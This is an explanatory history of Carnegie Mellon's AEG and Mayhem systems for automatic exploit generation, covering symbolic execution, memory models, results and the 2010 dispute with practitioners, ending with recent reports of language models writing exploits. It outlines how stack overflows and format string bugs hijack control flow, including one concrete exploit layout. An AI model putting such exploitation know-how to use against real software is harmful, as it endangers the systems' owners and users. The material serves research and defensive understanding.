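# The Carnegie Mellon research behind Mayhem: automatic exploit generation, binary analysis and veritesting, 2011–2014

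## What problem did the researchers set out to solve?

Automatic exploit generation is the problem of finding a bug in a program and producing a working exploit for it without human help. An exploit is an input that uses a bug to make a program do what an attacker wants, typically to open a command shell from which the attacker can run any other command. Between 2011 and 2014, David Brumley's group at Carnegie Mellon University published three systems that search for bugs by turning a program's behaviour into logical formulas and solving them.

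The first system, AEG, needs a program's source code. Thanassis Avgerinos, Sang Kil Cha, Brent Lim Tze Hao and Brumley presented it in *AEG* at the NDSS security symposium in San Diego in February 2011. Mayhem works on binaries, meaning compiled programs without their source code. Cha, Avgerinos, Brumley and a new co-author, Alexandre Rebert, presented it in *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code* at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in San Francisco in May 2012. The same four people built MergePoint on top of Mayhem and ran it on 33,248 programs from Debian Linux. They described it in *Enhancing Symbolic Execution with Veritesting* at a software engineering conference in Hyderabad in 2014.

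Brumley, Avgerinos and Rebert also started a company, ForAllSecure, in 2012. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU-spinoff ForAllSecure wins $2 million top prize* gives that date and reports the company's victory in a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The company later changed its name to Mayhem Security, and the security firm Bugcrowd bought it in November 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

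### Too many bugs

Large software projects have far more known bugs than their developers can fix. Cha and colleagues counted over 90,000 open bugs in Ubuntu Linux's bug database, and by January 2013 the number had passed 103,000, according to *Automatic Exploit Generation*, the group's 2014 overview. Many bugs are useless to an attacker. For instance, writing 12 bytes into an 11-byte array breaks the rules of C, but most compilers pad the array, so the extra byte lands in unused space.

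A small experiment in the overview illustrates the ratio of exploitable bugs to all bugs. In June 2012 the group took the 1,168 programs in one Debian directory and ran each with every single-letter option, followed by a very long file name. The test took thirteen minutes and produced 756 crashes, which the researchers traced to 52 distinct bugs in 29 programs. They checked the bugs by hand and found that an attacker could use five of them to take control of the program.

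A developer with 52 bug reports would like to know which five to fix first, and finding out takes an expert. The group proposed using a tool to identify dangerous bugs by generating exploits for them. An input that opens a shell is strong evidence that a bug is dangerous. Failure to generate an exploit is much weaker evidence that a bug is harmless, since the bug may be dangerous but too hard for the tool to exploit. The group acknowledged that its tools miss exploitable bugs.

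Attackers could also use tools that generate exploits automatically. Avgerinos and colleagues argued in 2011 that defenders should therefore stop assuming that untrained attackers cannot write exploits for zero-days, vulnerabilities unknown to the software's maintainers.

### How an attacker takes control

The systems concentrate on the control-flow hijack, in which an attacker controls which instruction the program runs next. The processor keeps that instruction's address in a register called the instruction pointer. When one function calls another, the program saves the address at which it should later resume. This return address goes on the stack, a region of memory that also holds the functions' local variables. When the called function finishes, the processor loads the value in that slot into the instruction pointer and continues from there, even if the value has changed since the program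 saved it.

A stack buffer overflow takes advantage of this. The group's example in the overview is acpi_listen, a Debian utility that copied a command-line argument into a 108-byte buffer without checking its length. On the group's machine, another 28 bytes of local data lay between the buffer and the 4-byte return address, so a 140-byte argument filled the buffer and overwrote the local data and the return address. The exploit consisted of 21 bytes of shellcode (machine code that starts a shell), followed by 115 bytes of filler and the address of the buffer. When the function returned, the processor jumped to the shellcode.

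The other relevant bug is the format string bug. C's printing functions take a template, called the format string, with markers such as %s where the function should insert values. The programmer is supposed to write the template, but if the program passes the user's text as the template instead, the user can include markers that make the function read whatever is on the stack in place of the missing values. The marker %n makes the function store the number of characters printed so far at an address taken from the stack. An attacker who controls that address can overwrite a return address without overflowing a buffer. Cha and colleagues illustrate the bug with orzHttpd, a web server that used each visitor's request as the template when writing to its log.

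Operating systems have two common defences against these hijacks. DEP (data execution prevention) lets a page of memory be writable or executable but not both, so shellcode in a buffer will not run. ASLR (address space layout randomisation) places regions of memory at random addresses, so an attacker who overwrites the return address does not know where to point it. A wrong guess usually crashes the program.

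Neither defence removes the bug, and attackers have ways around both. They can get around DEP by pointing the return address at code already in memory, such as the C library's function for running a shell command. ASLR offers less protection on 32-bit systems, which have fewer addresses to choose from. The overview also notes that in January 2013 Linux often left the program's own code at a fixed address. The AEG paper put robustness against DEP and ASLR outside its scope, so a "working exploit" in that paper did not have to get past either defence.

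### Symbolic execution

All three systems find bugs by symbolic execution, a technique from the mid-1970s. It runs a program on unknowns instead of fixed inputs and records the conditions that lead down each path. Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques*, explain it with a small function of two integers, a and b, which in outline does this:

```
x = 1, y = 0
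if a is not 0:
    y = x + 3
    if b is 0:
        x = 2 * (a + b)
fail if x equals y
```

Symbolic execution keeps a and b as symbols instead of giving them numbers, as a normal run would. Because a has no fixed value, the first "if" could go either way, so symbolic execution splits the run in two and follows both branches, noting a = 0 for one and a ≠ 0 for the other. The second "if" splits the run again. Joining the conditions along a path gives its path predicate, the formula that an input must satisfy to make the program follow that path.

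| Path predicate | x at the end | y at the end | Can the program fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| a ≠ 0 ∧ b ≠ 0 | 1 | 4 | No |
| a ≠ 0 ∧ b = 0 | 2(a + b) | 4 | If 2(a + b) = 4 |

To look for a failing input on the last path, the tool adds the failure condition to the path predicate:

a ≠ 0 ∧ b = 0 ∧ 2(a + b) = 4

It passes this formula to an SMT solver, a program that finds values satisfying a logical formula or shows that there are none. Here the solver returns a = 2 and b = 0, and anyone can confirm the failure by running the program on those numbers. Sometimes a path predicate contradicts itself, for example by requiring x to be both even and equal to 3. No input can take such a path, so the tool drops it.

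Solving these formulas is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case, but most of the formulas that come up are easy. In one of the group's experiments, which involved 5.6 million queries, the solver took a second or less on 99.98% of those it answered.

Exploit generation also adds a condition to a path predicate. If that condition is "the return address points to the attacker's code" instead of "x equals y", a solution to the formula is an exploit.

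The trouble is that the number of paths grows so quickly. The little function has only three because one "if" sits inside the other, but n independent branches give 2^n paths: 1,024 for ten branches, over a million for twenty, and over a billion for thirty. A loop that tests every character of its input adds a branch per character. The veritesting paper by Avgerinos and colleagues contains a seven-line program that checks each of 100 characters for the letter B, and it has 2^100 paths, or about 1.3 × 10^30. Going through them at a billion paths a second would take about 40 trillion years.

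This problem, called path explosion, arises quickly in real software. *KLEE*, a 2008 paper by Cadar, Dunbar and Engler, describes a symbolic execution tool from Stanford University. The paper reports up to 95,982 simultaneous states, each a partly explored path, when the tool tested hostid, a utility that only prints an identifier for the machine.

### Fuzzing and concolic execution

Fuzzing uses no formulas. A fuzzer runs a program on very many mutated or random inputs and checks for crashes, as the group did with its Debian directory. Fuzzing takes few resources and finds many bugs, but it does badly when a bug needs one particular value. Molnar's lecture slides, *Whitebox Fuzzing*, give the example of a program that adds 3 to a 32-bit number and fails only if the result is 13. A random guess has one chance in 2^32, about 4.3 billion, of triggering the failure.

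Concolic execution (from "concrete" and "symbolic") is symbolic execution that follows the path taken by one concrete input. When Molnar's program runs on 5, the tool records the condition x + 3 ≠ 13. It then negates the condition to x + 3 = 13 and uses the solver to find an input that satisfies it, which is 10.

For the function with a and b, the tool starts from a = 1 and b = 1 and records a ≠ 0 ∧ b ≠ 0. Negating the last condition might produce a = 1 and b = 0. This input takes the dangerous path but doesn't trigger the failure, because 2(a + b) is 2 and y is 4. To trigger it, the tool must also add the failure condition to the formula.

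### What existed before 2011

Symbolic execution was already a good way to find bugs. Cadar and colleagues ran KLEE on 452 programs and found 56 serious bugs, three of which had existed for over 15 years in Coreutils, the basic command-line tools of Linux systems. For each bug, KLEE generates a test case, an input that reproduces the error.

Microsoft's SAGE used concolic execution instead. *Automated Whitebox Fuzz Testing* (Godefroid, Levin and Molnar, 2008) described the method. SAGE records a run on a well-formed input, collects the conditions along the way, negates them one at a time and solves for new inputs. *Billions and Billions of Constraints* (Bounimova, Godefroid and Molnar, 2012) reported over 400 machine-years of computation and credited the approach with a third of the file-fuzzing bugs found during the development of Windows 7. Like KLEE, SAGE found bugs but left a human to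 determine whether an attacker could exploit them.

Brumley had earlier taken a different approach, which starts from a security patch. In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008), he, Poosankam and colleagues pointed out that a patch often adds a missing check, and that an input which fails the new check will probably trigger the bug in the old version. Their example program computes a buffer size by adding 2 to an even input and 3 to an odd one. If the input is large enough, the 32-bit sum wraps round to a value near zero. The patched version checks that the sum is larger than the input, and only the three largest of the 4.3 billion possible inputs fail that check. A solver finds one of them directly. The method worked on five Microsoft programs, usually within a few minutes.

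The title of the 2008 paper overstated the result, because Brumley and colleagues called any input that violates a chosen safety rule an exploit, even one that only crashes the program. In April, some weeks before the paper's May conference, Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) objected that this was not a "working exploit" and that the paper had automated only one of the many steps towards one. The objection was fair, and the AEG paper later conceded that the 2008 work had speculated about opening a shell without demonstrating it.

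Sean Heelan, then a master's student at Oxford, did produce working exploits. His thesis, which he summarised in *Game Over! Thank you for playing Academia* (Heelan, 2009), dealt with buffer overflows that overwrite a return address, a function pointer, or the destination of a later write to memory. In *PhD Thesis*, a post on his later doctoral work, he described the method as concolic execution on an input that crashes the program. It combined the resulting formula with a condition for a successful exploit and passed both to an SMT solver. He tried it on benchmarks that included a vulnerability in a large server application.

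Avgerinos and colleagues gave Heelan's thesis a single sentence, describing its techniques as roughly analogous to those of the 2008 patch-based work. That undersells the thesis, because its exploits redirected the program to the attacker's code, which the 2008 exploits did not have to do.

Heelan also doubted that better bug finders would solve exploit generation as a by-product. A test generator can derive each new input from the path the program has just taken, but some exploits depend on information that the crashing run does not reveal, such as how to arrange the heap, the memory a program requests while it runs.

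Heelan's method needed a crash to start from and had no way to find one. A bug finder such as KLEE could in principle have supplied it, but combining the two was not straightforward. KLEE works from source code, which does not show where the compiled program will keep its buffers and return addresses, and an exploit depends on those locations. KLEE also tries to run every line of a program at least once, while an overflow may need the same copying loop to run hundreds of times. "AEG: Automatic Exploit Generation" describes a system that both finds the bug and writes the exploit, and presents it as the first to do so end to end.

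## How did AEG work, and why did practitioners object?

AEG treats an exploit as the solution of a formula. Avgerinos and colleagues define an exploit as an input x that satisfies two predicates at once:

Bug(x) ∧ Exploit(x)

The bug predicate is the path predicate of a run that breaks a safety rule, such as the rule against writing outside a buffer. An input that satisfies only this predicate triggers the bug but often just crashes the program. The exploit predicate describes what the attacker needs in memory, which for a shell is intact shellcode and a return address that points to it. An attacker who only wanted a crash could use a weaker predicate, such as one that requires only an invalid return address.

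### From source code to a shell

AEG works on both a program's source code and its binary. Bugs are easier to find in source code, which still has variables and named buffers, but an exploit needs addresses from the binary. The user therefore compiles the program twice, into an ordinary binary and into LLVM bytecode, the intermediate form that KLEE runs.

The paper's worked example is iwconfig, a Linux utility for wireless settings with about 3,400 lines of C. One of its functions copies a command-line argument into a buffer without checking the length. AEG first searches the bytecode with an extended version of KLEE until it reaches a path on which the copy overruns the buffer. The solver then produces an input that follows this path, here an argument of more than 32 bytes.

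Next, AEG runs the binary on that input under a debugger and stops it at the vulnerable function. It records where the buffer and the return address are, and what is on the stack between them.

With this information, AEG can write the exploit predicate as constraints on particular bytes of memory, requiring some to equal the shellcode and others to equal its address. It adds these constraints to the path predicate and uses the solver to look for an input that satisfies the whole formula. If there is none, AEG tries other shellcode from a set of about twenty pieces, and other places to put it. If that fails too, it searches for another bug.

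Finally, AEG runs the binary with the solution as input and checks that a shell opens. If AEG has the memory layout wrong, the input fails this test, so such errors make AEG miss exploits but not report false ones. For iwconfig, the whole process took 1.5 seconds. The shell had administrator rights because iwconfig ran with them.

AEG uses a technique called "stack restoration", which later caused a dispute. An overflow that reaches the return address also overwrites whatever lies between the buffer and that address, and sometimes data beyond it. If the program uses one of those values before the function returns, it may crash before the attacker gains control. This can happen in htget, a small download program, where a careless overflow destroys an argument that the function still needs. Stack restoration is meant to prevent this by adding constraints that require the overwritten values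 to stay as they were in the debugger run.

### Shrinking the search

Most of the paper's new technique addresses path explosion. Avgerinos and colleagues illustrate the problem with a loop that copies a string from a 42-byte input into a 20-byte buffer and stops at the first zero byte, which marks the end of a string in C. Any of the 42 bytes could be the first zero, so ordinary symbolic execution starts 42 interpreters, each following the path for a different string length. Exploring the short strings wastes time because they cannot overflow the buffer.

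Preconditioned symbolic execution adds a condition to the path predicate before the search starts. Here the condition is that the string has a given length n, so its first n bytes are nonzero and the next is zero. On each pass through the loop, the branch on which copying stops early contradicts the precondition, and AEG drops it without calling the solver, so a single interpreter covers the whole loop. The precondition rules out only one of the 256 possible values for each byte of the string, so almost all the saving comes from exploring fewer paths.

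A precondition loses no exploits if every exploit satisfies it:

Bug(x) ∧ Exploit(x) ⇒ Precondition(x)

AEG does not require this. Its search is deliberately smaller and will miss some exploits. It supports four preconditions. The table gives the number of interpreters for a program with N branches that each test one byte, then a copying loop, then M more such branches. S is the length of the input and P the length of a known prefix. The last column gives the number for N = M = 10, S = 42 and P = 8.

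| Precondition | What is fixed in advance | Interpreters | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 2^N · S · 2^M | 44,040,192 |
| Known length | The length of the input | 2^N · 2^M | 1,048,576 |
| Known prefix | The first P bytes | 2^(N−P) · (S−P) · 2^M | 139,264 |
| Concolic execution | Every byte | 1 | 1 |

AEG infers the input length by finding the largest fixed-size buffer in the program and adding at least 10%. The user has to supply any prefix, such as the eight bytes that begin every PNG image, and AEG will then miss any bug that needs a malformed header. Concolic execution suits someone who already has an input that crashes the program and wants an exploit, which was the starting point of Heelan's thesis.

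Even a million paths are too many to explore in arbitrary order, so AEG ranks them with two heuristics. The first, buggy-path-first, is based on the idea that a programmer who has made one mistake with a buffer has probably made another nearby. KLEE stops following a path when it finds a bug, whereas AEG gives that path higher priority. This helped with the program tipxd, which allocates one byte too few for a file name. That bug is harmless, but further along the same path tipxd uses the name as a format string, which AEG exploited.

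AEG's second heuristic, loop exhaustion, gives high priority to one interpreter that stays in a loop as long as possible, and the lowest priority to all the others in that loop. Tools that aim for code coverage often stop exploring a loop after a few passes, far too few to overflow a large buffer.

### Results

AEG produced 16 exploits for 14 open-source programs. Two used format string bugs and the rest used stack buffer overflows. Ten required no help from the user: four needed no precondition and six needed only the inferred length. Another five needed a prefix or similar hint. For the mail server xmail, for example, the user had to specify that the input contained an "@" sign. The last, for the web server corehttp, needed a nearly complete request, because AEG otherwise got stuck trying different positions for the spaces and line endings.

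Avgerinos and colleagues report an average time of 114.6 seconds per exploit, although the individual times they list average 119.8. Both averages are misleading because xmail took over 21 minutes, while nine of the sixteen exploits took less than 20 seconds.

With a limit of 10,000 seconds per bug, the length precondition almost tripled the number of exploitable bugs that AEG found. Ordinary KLEE found only the iwconfig bug, though this comparison favors AEG a little because overflows were not KLEE's main target.

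The researchers picked the 14 programs from public lists of known vulnerabilities, so the results show that AEG can exploit bugs of this kind but give little indication of how often it would succeed on a program chosen at random. Two of the bugs were zero-days, one in htget and one in expect, a scripting tool. An attacker triggers both through environment variables, the settings a program inherits from whoever starts it. Someone who can choose those settings usually has access to the machine already, and Avgerinos and colleagues call such attacks not "terribly exciting". Their point was that AEG had found and exploited the bugs without anyone specifying where to look.

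### The dispute of December 2010

In the paper's introduction, the group made a much bigger claim, that practical automatic exploit generation "fundamentally changes the perceived capabilities of attackers". The paper was online two months before the conference, and professional exploit writers read it.

Dave Aitel, the founder of the security firm Immunity, started the argument on the firm's Dailydave mailing list on 10 December. Aitel (2010), in *Automatic Exploitation Paper Peer Review*, wrote that "trivial problems are easy to automate" and called the introduction "pure media trolling". He also mocked the zero-days, which he said were in an old version of expect and a 2003 version of iwconfig. He was wrong about iwconfig, since that bug was already public and AEG rediscovered it. The other zero-day was in htget, according to the abstract that Aitel pasted into his message. The error barely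 weakens his criticism, because htget was hardly a more important target.

Charlie Miller (2010), a security researcher, replied the same day with a list of what AEG could not handle: heap overflows, stack canaries, programs without source code, ASLR and DEP. (A stack canary is a secret value placed before the return address. The program checks it before returning and stops if an overflow has changed it.) Given these restrictions, Miller found it hard to see any practical impact.

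Miller's list is accurate, but most of it was already in the paper. The scope statement excludes ASLR, DEP and programs without source code, and a later passage adds that AEG cannot handle state-of-the-art protections, which would cover canaries. The source code requirement was also slightly less strict than it sounds. At a hacking competition in 2010, the group ran a binary through a decompiler, corrected some of the output by hand, and got an exploit from AEG in under a minute. Still, the introduction made a claim about what attackers can do, and a tool that works only with the standard defences switched off is poor evidence for it.

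Sean Heelan, who by then worked at Immunity, wrote the most detailed criticism, *Misleading the Public for Fun and Profit*. He disputed the idea that untrained attackers could not exploit bugs like these. He wrote that people who had never seen a debugger were writing exploits of this quality within a couple of days in Immunity's most basic class. He called the bugs "low hanging, fuzzable fruit" and argued that AEG did not apply to harder ones.

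Heelan's objection is a good one. He concedes that beginners can exploit simple bugs, which is roughly what the group had concluded, but his argument implies that AEG had not changed anything. Avgerinos and colleagues did not compare AEG with a fuzzer, the obvious way to test whether the bugs were easy to find. Their later experiment on Debian suggests that Heelan was right, since a crude fuzzing script found the exploitable bugs, although it could not distinguish them from the others.

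Heelan also had two technical complaints. The first was that the paper's discussion of future work called support for heap overflows "a straight-forward extension". The compiler decides what sits next to a buffer on the stack, but a heap buffer's neighbours depend on which pieces of memory the program has requested and released so far. The attacker must therefore find inputs that make the program arrange its memory in a way the exploit can use. Heelan called this a difficult problem that the paper ignored completely. He was right, and the group's later writing supports his view.

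His second complaint was that stack restoration can fail. Some of the values AEG restores are pointers to heap objects, which may be at different addresses the next time the program runs, making the restored pointers wrong. Aitel made the same point with a short example. The problem is real, but it does not cast doubt on the 16 exploits, because many programs lay out their heap the same way on every run when ASLR is off, and AEG's final test would normally expose an exploit that depended on a stale pointer. However, the paper's statement that AEG "properly handles" the situation is true only in the restricted setting of the experiments.

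The group replied on its website that the original complaint was mostly about the introduction and that there was "no legitimate complaint about the research itself". Aitel quoted this on the list on 15 December and invited the researchers to defend the work there. He added that AEG had only a fixed set of twenty payloads and no method for building shellcode that survives the program's changes to its input, such as conversion to Unicode. This criticism is partly fair. AEG's formula includes those changes, so the solver can sometimes work around them, but it cannot build a new payload when none of the twenty will fit.

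The group had also invited Heelan to call or visit if he had scientific issues to discuss. Heelan answered on 16 December that he had already emailed them his technical objections. He had received one reply, which asked for a phone call instead. He declined because he thought technical points get lost in conversation, and he heard nothing more. Most of his post attacked the introduction, as the group said, but his complaints about heap and stack restoration were about the research.

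Julien Vanegue (2010), a security researcher who described himself as neither fully academic nor fully practical, defended the paper. He called it "high quality formal research" and doubted that the industry's best experts could have produced the formal part. He thought the researchers had not tried to fool anyone but were "under-educated in the area of exploitation", and he would have liked more comparison with Heelan's thesis. His assessment seems about right, since the criticisms above refute the paper's claims about attackers but not its formula or preconditions.

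### What happened next

By 2014 the group had come partly round to its critics' view. In *Automatic Exploit Generation*, an overview for a general computing audience, the group wrote that research on the problem was "in its infancy" and could not yet produce "weapons-grade exploits for an arbitrary program". Its tools could typically handle buffer overflows in programs the size of common Linux utilities, but not large programs with deeply buried bugs, such as Internet Explorer. The group had earlier treated heap overflows as a straightforward extension, but now wrote that they posed "difficult challenges" on modern operating systems.

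The overview also reports that Mayhem produced exploits for four of the five exploitable bugs in the Debian experiment, taking between 0.5 and 28 seconds. It failed on the fifth because a single constraint was too hard for the solver. The researchers found by hand that the constraint was redundant, and without it Mayhem needed less than five seconds.

The group acknowledged that pessimists had "rightfully" pointed to problems of scale, citing a 2012 paper by Vanegue, Heelan and Rolf Rolles, but said it was more optimistic. Heelan summarised that paper as arguing that better solvers would not be enough. If a formula leaves out how the input affects memory layout, no solver can find an exploit that depends on that layout.

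Heelan returned to the subject for a doctorate in 2016. He had come to think that all the existing systems, including his own from 2009, were conceptually flawed because they tried to turn a crashing input into an exploit in one step. A human usually discards most of that input and uses the bug as one component of a longer program. *Gollum* (2019) describes a system that splits the work into stages and attacks each with a search similar to fuzzing. The system first assumes a convenient heap layout and checks whether it would allow an exploit, and only then looks for a way to produce that layout. Heelan tested it on ten known heap overflows in the PHP and Python interpreters. Gollum did not have to find the bugs, and his research did not address ASLR, so the extension was still far from complete.

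Language models have since gone well beyond these systems. In May 2025 Heelan used OpenAI's o3 to find a zero-day in the Linux kernel, as Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs* recounts. Heelan (2026), in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, reported that agents built on two commercial models had written over 40 exploits for a zero-day in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter, with various modern defences switched on. The agents used known gaps in those defences rather than new ways of breaking them. Brumley now also describes exploitation as a series of steps. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, gave nine models 41 known bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine. An unreleased Anthropic model ran its own code on 18 of them, while the eight public models together did so on one. In November, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's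 New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026), OpenAI announced that an automated system had found 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel and exploited 948. Heelan had written in 2010 that a tool he could point at Firefox would change the threat, but that it was "a long, long way" off. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, describe something close to it, a freely downloadable model that compromised six successive Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. The model worked from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped, and it failed against Chrome.

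## How did Mayhem work without source code?

AEG relied on source code to find bugs. A binary has no variables or types, only instructions that move numbers between registers and memory addresses, and nothing in it marks 108 neighbouring addresses as a buffer. A binary also takes far more steps to do the same work. On iwconfig, AEG executed 10,876 bytecode instructions, while Mayhem's run covered 394,876 machine instructions.

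Mayhem therefore looks for the consequences of a bug by checking whether the instruction pointer, or the template passed to a printing function, depends on the attacker's input. If so, it adds the conditions for a working exploit to the path predicate, as AEG does, and passes the resulting formula to the solver. Cha and colleagues wanted people who have only the compiled program to be able to check its security themselves.

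### Dividing the work

Symbolic execution is slow because software has to simulate every instruction, and most of a program's instructions don't process the attacker's input. The web server orzHttpd, for instance, runs millions of such instructions before it can accept its first connection. Mayhem splits the work between a client process, which runs the binary directly on the processor, and a server process, which does the symbolic reasoning.

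The user first specifies which input an attacker could control, such as 400-byte packets arriving on port 80. The client labels those bytes as tainted and tracks the label as the program copies them and calculates with them. Instructions that handle no tainted data run at full speed. The client sends any block that does handle tainted data to the server, which translates it into a simpler language and executes it on symbols. At a branch that depends on the input, the client pauses while the server uses the solver to find which directions are possible and sends back the one to follow.

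In 24 Linux programs, fewer than 5% of the instructions were tainted, and skipping symbolic execution of the rest made Mayhem about eight times faster. On iwconfig, only 2,200 of the 394,876 instructions needed symbolic execution. But taint tracking can miss some of the attacker's influence. If a program tests an input byte and then sets a variable to 1 or 0, the variable depends on the input even though the program never copied any input into it.

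### Hybrid execution

When a branch can go both ways, Mayhem has two paths to explore. Earlier tools handled this with either online or offline execution. Online execution, which KLEE and AEG use, forks at the branch, keeping a copy of the program's state in memory for each path and switching between them. It never repeats an instruction, but the copies eventually fill the memory. Offline execution, which is SAGE's concolic method, needs little memory, but it restarts the program for every new path and repeats the same opening instructions.

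Mayhem's hybrid execution begins online, forking at each branch until it reaches a cap on memory or on the number of live paths. It then saves paths as checkpoints instead of forking. A checkpoint contains the path predicate and the information needed to resume, but not the contents of the program's memory, so it is small (30 kilobytes on average in one experiment). Once the paths in memory have finished, Mayhem picks a checkpoint and solves its path predicate to get an input that follows the same path. It runs the program on that input at native speed to the point where it saved the path, then reloads the predicate and resumes forking.

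The replay repeats instructions, as offline execution does, but not the symbolic reasoning about them, which is the slow part. The client also has to keep a separate version of the file system and network state for each path, so that a file written on one path doesn't appear on another.

Cha and colleagues timed Mayhem on echo, a utility that prints its arguments, with six bytes of symbolic input. With a cap of one live path, which amounts to offline execution, Mayhem took 1,400 seconds to explore every path. With a cap of 128, which it never reached, it ran purely online and took about 25 seconds.

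This 56-fold gap is weaker evidence against restarting than it looks. Replaying earlier paths took just over a quarter of the offline time, so without replay the run would still have taken about 1,000 seconds. Most of the gap came from Pin, the tool the client uses to monitor a running program. Pin caches code it has already processed, and the cache works much better when a single run switches between paths. The researchers credit the cache with a 40-fold speedup and say this applies to their implementation.

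The group ran hybrid and offline execution for an hour each on MiniShare, a Windows program with a graphical interface, and hybrid execution was ten times faster. In a longer test on echo, online execution reached its limit after a few minutes and began abandoning paths, while hybrid execution stayed within its memory cap.

### Addresses that depend on the input

Programs often use input to choose a memory address. For example, the paper's to_lower function, which converts text to lower case, may look up each character's code n in a table of 256 entries. If n is a symbol, so is the address, and a symbolic execution tool has to decide what the program read.

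One option is to fix n at a single value, such as 65, the code for "A". The result is then always 97, the code for "a", and the solver can no longer choose that byte to suit an exploit. The first version of Mayhem did this and usually could not satisfy the conditions for an exploit. At the other extreme, the formula can refer to any of the 4.3 billion addresses in a 32-bit memory, but it is then very slow to solve.

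Mayhem's index-based memory model is a compromise that keeps only some addresses symbolic. Mayhem fixes a symbolic address to a single value when the program writes to it, but keeps the address symbolic when the program reads from it if the range of possible addresses is small (fewer than 1,024 in the experiments).

Mayhem finds the range by using the solver for a binary search. It checks whether the address can lie in the lower half of memory, then keeps halving the remaining interval until it has both bounds. This took about 54 queries per read, so the group added three shortcuts. The first, value-set analysis, estimates the range from the program's arithmetic. For example, if a program adds 1 to an input byte and doubles the result, the final value must be an even number between 2 and 512. The solver then only has to tighten that estimate, perhaps to between 2 and 64 if the path predicate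 requires the byte to be below 32. The second shortcut caches ranges from earlier reads, and the third reuses cached answers for formulas that differ only in variable names.

Cha and colleagues added the shortcuts one at a time while Mayhem searched for a known bug in atphttpd, another web server:

| Shortcuts in use | Solver queries to find ranges | Seconds to find the bug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 217,179 | 1,841 |
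| Value-set analysis | 49,424 | 437 |
| Value-set analysis and cached ranges | 10,331 | 187 |
| All three | 242 | 77 |

The researchers did not expect the last cache to work so well on every program, because it depends on splitting the path predicate into parts that share no variables.

Once Mayhem has the range, it writes the table into the formula as a search tree, a set of nested comparisons that lead to the right entry. A plain tree for to_lower would have 256 leaves, one per entry. But most of the entries follow simple patterns, so Mayhem merges neighbouring entries that lie on a straight line. Only the capital letters, with codes 65 to 90, change in the conversion, and each moves up by 32. The tree therefore needs only three leaves:

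```
if n < 91:
    if n < 65:  n
    else:       n + 32
else:           n
```

(The formula printed in the paper has 64 instead of 65, which would turn the @ sign into a backtick.)

If an exploit needs the byte 104, the code for "h", after the conversion, the solver works out from the tree that n must be 104 or 72, so the attacker can send "h" or "H". If the exploit needs the byte 72, there is no solution because the conversion makes every capital letter lowercase, and Mayhem has to look for a different exploit.

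Mayhem took 1,754 seconds to produce an exploit for atphttpd with an unbalanced tree, 425 with a balanced one and 192 after merging entries. Without a tree, it failed to produce one within the time limit.

If the range is too large, Mayhem does fix the address, and its choice matters when an overflow overwrites a pointer that the program uses before the function returns. Stack restoration was meant to handle this situation in AEG. Mayhem first checks whether the pointer can lead to an invalid address, and if so it saves an input that crashes the program. It then tries to point the pointer at other data from the attacker, preferring the data with the fewest constraints, so that the program can complete the read and reach the return. This avoids Heelan and Aitel's objection to AEG because the pointer's old value no longer matters, but the attacker's data still has to be at a predictable address.

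Baldoni and colleagues report that angr, an open-source framework for analysing binaries, adopted Mayhem's memory model and extended it to writes that can reach up to 128 addresses.

### The test on 29 programs

The group tested Mayhem on 29 vulnerable programs, 22 for Linux and seven for Windows, and it produced a working exploit for each. Four used format string bugs and 25 used stack buffer overflows. Generating an exploit took from 2 seconds for iwconfig to 13,260 seconds (about 3.7 hours) for the Windows program Dizzy. The median was 22 seconds, but every Windows program took at least two minutes.

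Without its index-based memory model, Mayhem failed to exploit twelve of the programs, including all seven for Windows, even after several hours. This is the paper's best evidence that the model helps Mayhem produce exploits as well as run faster.

Two of the bugs were zero-days, in FreeRadius and Gnugol. Mayhem found both with no hint except the length of the input. The attacks come through environment variables, as with AEG's zero-days.

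The paper presents Mayhem as a system for automatically finding exploitable bugs, but the zero-days support this better than the other results do. The paper's results table shows that Mayhem needed only an input length for 14 programs and an input prefix for five. For the remaining ten, including six of the seven Windows programs, the researchers gave Mayhem an input that already crashed the program. Someone else had found those bugs, and Mayhem only turned the crashes into exploits, as Heelan's 2009 method did.

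The true number may be higher than ten. In a separate experiment, Cha and colleagues took six programs that they describe as requiring a crashing input, though the table lists four of them as needing only a prefix. They shortened the input and measured how long Mayhem took. Most of the programs had a sudden threshold where removing a single character could make Mayhem fail to find the bug within the time limit, so for these programs Mayhem needed almost all of the crashing input.

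The test also gives no success rate, because the paper lists only programs that Mayhem exploited.

Working without source code made Mayhem 3.4 times slower than AEG on average. The paper gives this figure for eight programs but lists times for only six, on which Mayhem took two to eight times as long. That is a modest slowdown, considering how many more instructions it had to process. Mayhem's code coverage also compared well with KLEE's. In up to an hour on each of 25 Coreutils programs, Mayhem reached every line of 13, while KLEE, working from source code, did so for 12. Most of these were the smallest programs in the collection, so the comparison is rough.

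Larger programs would have been harder to analyse because Mayhem modelled only about 30 Linux system calls (requests a program makes to the operating system) and 12 Windows library functions. It also could not analyse programs whose threads interact, and the group left heap overflows to future work.

### Is every report a real, exploitable bug?

Cha and colleagues say that Mayhem produces a working exploit for every bug it reports, which guarantees that each report is "actionable and security-critical". They add that Mayhem does not try to bypass ASLR and DEP, and that these defenses "will likely protect systems against exploits we generate".

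Both statements can be true, but the second limits the first. An exploit that opens a shell proves that the bug exists and that an attacker can take control when the defences are off. Few bug finders produce evidence that strong, and it is a good reason to fix the bug, since a defence may be missing or fail. But it does not show that an attacker could use the exploit on an ordinary, up-to-date machine, which is how many readers would understand "security-critical".

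The group had already built a system, *Q*, that converts an exploit these defences stop into one that gets past both, and had used it on nine real exploits (Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley, 2011). Cha and colleagues suggested passing Mayhem's exploits to Q but did not try it.

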